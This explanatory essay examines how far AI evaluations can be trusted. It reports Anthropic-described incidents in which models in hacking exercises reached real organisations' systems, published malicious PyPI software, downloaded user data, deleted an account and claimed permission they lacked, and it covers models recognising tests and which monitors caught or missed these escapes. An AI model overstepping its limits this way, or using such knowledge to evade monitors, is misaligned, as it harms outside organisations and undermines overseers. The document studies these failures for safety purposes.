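Suppose a model completes 3,000 simulated tasks without doing anything forbidden. By the 3/*n* rule, its rate of forbidden actions is below about 0.1%. If it recognised 41% of the tasks as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of its usual habits, only about 1,770 tasks are informative, and the limit rises only slightly, to 0.17%. But if it recognised every task, the results are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Testers can count only the times a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, so they miss any times it notices one without mentioning it.

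### Simulated tests that reached real systems

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden information. Anthropic runs these exercises without the safeguards against hacking that its released models have.

In some exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made access possible. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which models entered real organisations' systems. It added a fourth in a fuller assessment published in September. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

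| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a company's database | The session timed out |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The model lost access |
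| **An internal research model** | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| **An early Claude Opus 4.6** | Broke into an outside system after a fault prevented it from abandoning an impossible task | The model reached its output limit |

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had since run experiments on the transcripts that pointed to biased reasoning and recklessness.

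In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly treated the results as real after only 1% of its actions. It treated them as part of a simulation after 72% and did not address the question after the other 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because the researchers directly asked the copies, but not the original model, whether the evidence was real. However, this does not explain why the original model so often described real systems as simulated.

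The researchers also replayed moments from the incident with altered evidence. Shortly before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, they added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, much as before. When they included a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

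Timing also mattered. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged that the company was real in 89% of its answers to later questions, but in 75% it also maintained that it had permission to attack. It took some action against the company's system in about 69% of replays of the original transcript. A notice forbidding access reduced that rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

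The research model stopped on its own, which makes it look better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances were independent, so the model might also have continued indefinitely.

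Other language models classified most of the answers in these experiments, and people could not check all of the classifications. The comparisons between altered and unaltered transcripts are more reliable than any single percentage, because the same classifier labelled both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### What the tests before release had missed

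Anthropic had tested its released models beforehand but had not discovered that they might behave this badly. It had never run a hacking exercise that had both conflicting signs about whether the situation was real or simulated and a task with no permitted solution.

Anthropic also could not settle a choice between two versions of Mythos 5 from its tests. It had trained one on extra tasks meant to teach respect for boundaries, including some in which the right response was to accept failure. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

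Anthropic has since built a test based on the incidents, with an impossible exercise and a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning described at least part of the setting as fake, and this time it was right. A model that does harm only in simulations would be safe if it could always tell them from real settings, but the incidents show that models can't always do this. The new test is therefore good evidence that the newer models are less willing to cause harm in a setting they consider fake, but weaker evidence about how often they would mistake a real setting for a fake one.

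### Looking inside the model

Because a model's written reasoning may leave things out, Anthropic also examined the internal numbers that Mythos 5 produced as it worked. One tool uses a second program to turn these numbers into a paragraph of plain English. The researchers applied it to 234 actions in which the model had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the description contained a sign that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing nearby to suggest doubt.

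Another tool measures how closely the model's internal numbers resemble those that usually come before a given word. Numbers associated with words like "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results suggest that the model may have been less certain than its written reasoning indicated.

Anthropic considers this evidence weak. The tool that writes the descriptions can produce false ones, and some of its output is ambiguous. For example, it sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, which might reveal a hidden motive or might only summarise the text the model was writing. Durán and Jongsma raised a similar problem with medical programs, where users need a reason to trust the program that produces the explanations.

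Researchers also have no confirmed answers about what a model believes to compare such a tool's results with, so they can't easily calculate its error rate. They could test the tool on models trained to hide a particular fact, much as astronomers tested their imaging software on artificial sources. Good results would support using the tool on similar models, but a belief that arose by accident in ordinary training might look different inside the network.

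### Judging research proposals

An attack on a real company is plainly a failure, but it is harder to tell whether a model has given good advice about which research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions in place of known outcomes. A Claude model wrote proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

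Baig and colleagues measured agreement among the experts by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Before the discussions, the two sides agreed 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. The other pair had not taken part in the same discussion, so one researcher persuading another cannot fully explain the rise. Some researchers had misread a proposal at first.

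Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. A stricter calculation, which used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60%. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and since Baig and colleagues tested several models, luck may well have helped the best one. Fable 5 agreed with the labels 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one addressed it.

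Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although they are among the best on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would score that low about 6% of the time, and several models were tested, so the score is not evidence that a model's judgement is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, but so far strong performance on other tasks has not been enough.

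The labels can be used to test whether a model shares the judgement of experienced researchers in fairly clear cases. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there is no way to tell from the labels whether either would have led to useful results. If the experts shared a mistaken belief about which methods work, a model that avoided the mistake would get a lower score. Baig and colleagues also removed the pairs on which experts were unsure or gave similar scores, and those may be the decisions a laboratory most needs advice on.

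*TastyBench* tries to avoid relying on expert opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers will collect citations. Models did badly at this too, but the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure. A paper on a fashionable topic may collect them quickly whether or not it is good. A laboratory could get better evidence by carrying out both proposals in each pair, but that would be expensive, and its researchers might still disagree about which result was more valuable.

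### Open-ended work and forecasts

Models do much better at research when a program can score the result. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The company described its tests as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. An agent can therefore improve the score without anyone knowing how much it has reduced the underlying problem.

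Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers agents produced. This is stronger evidence than an opinion about a proposal, because a reviewer can check a finished paper for mistakes. One round of rejections can't show that the gap is growing, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

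Training may explain part of the gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers to millions of mathematical problems. They can't do the same for advice on a research programme if it takes years to find out whether the advice was good, or if experts never agree on whether it was.

Policy advice often contains forecasts that people can score later. Suppose a city asks a model whether to close a bus route, and the model gives a 70% chance that closing it will reduce bus travel by at least 5% within a year. If the city closes the route, it will find out. A common way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not:

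(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if bus travel falls that much

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not

A lower score is better. One forecast is little evidence of the model's accuracy, but if the model gives 100 separate events a 70% chance each, about 70 should happen. Chance alone could easily move that number by nine either way.

If the city keeps the route, it can't score the forecast, because it never sees what closing the route would have done. Bail courts have the same problem with defendants they detain. Forecasts are only part of the advice. The city also has to decide whether the savings are worth leaving some residents without a bus, and no later event will show whether it chose correctly.

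### The case for wide use

People can get a great deal from a language model without knowing its error rate if they limit the harm a mistake can do. A company may let a model draft emails but not send them, or suggest changes to a program but not install them. It can release a new model to a few users first and to more as the model builds a track record, and it can watch the model's actions and stop it when something looks wrong. Much of the output is also easy to check. A scientist who asks for ideas can discard the bad ones, as Holm suggested when she defended black boxes that give people something to investigate.

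Anthropic's assessment includes evidence on how well monitoring would have worked. The company tested several monitors on the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New monitors that halt a run when a model leaves its test environment** | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| **Filters against hacking in released models** | Caught | Caught | Caught |
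| **Safety check in Anthropic's coding tool** | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
| **Review of transcripts afterwards** | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The coding tool's safety check and the later review missed different incidents, so a company that used both would have noticed all three. This is a good reason to use several kinds of monitor. The new monitors caught all three, but this is less impressive because Anthropic had built them to detect escapes of this kind and there were only three cases. A monitor that misses 63% of such incidents would still have one chance in twenty of catching all three.

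Catching more incidents can mean more false alarms. The filters against hacking flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic does not use them in its hacking exercises because they would interrupt legitimate work too often. They are much less disruptive for ordinary customers, who seldom ask a model to attack a computer.

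Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences, including but not limited to training models to behave well. They think the most neglected defence is society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand failures and recover from them. A hospital with paper procedures ready for a computer failure is safer whether the cause is a storm, a criminal or an AI agent, and its staff can rehearse the failure without understanding any model.

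### Rare and irreversible harm

These safeguards work best when failures are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to repair. As with flight software, a trial may be far too short to reveal a very rare failure. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, the company that releases it should expect about 1,000 disasters in a billion tasks. Monitoring may reduce that number, but the company can't measure how well its monitors detect a failure it has not seen.

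Some harm is also done before anyone can respond. PyPI took less than an hour to remove the malicious software that Mythos 5 published, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new software in isolated environments. This limited the damage, but nobody had planned it as a safeguard. If the software had reached a hospital's computers, removing it from PyPI would not have recovered any data it had already copied.

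Scoring forecasts after the fact has a similar limit. A government could learn from 100 small forecasts that a model is usually well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often events happen. That record would help little if the government asked whether a new virus could escape from a laboratory, because the question is unlike the others and a wrong answer could kill many people before anyone scored it.

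*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) brings together people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years and others who expect slower change. They agree that AI should not yet control critical systems by itself. A model could still advise the operators of a power grid if they have time to consider its suggestions and some way to check them. An operator who approves every suggestion adds little protection, as with the supervisors who had a target for agreeing with a program.

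Limiting what a model can reach is the safeguard that depends least on predicting its behaviour. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. Engineers can test this isolation separately from the model, by searching for a way out before a run begins. The search has to be thorough, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with login details it found during its exercise, and the research model got there through the machines it had permission to attack.
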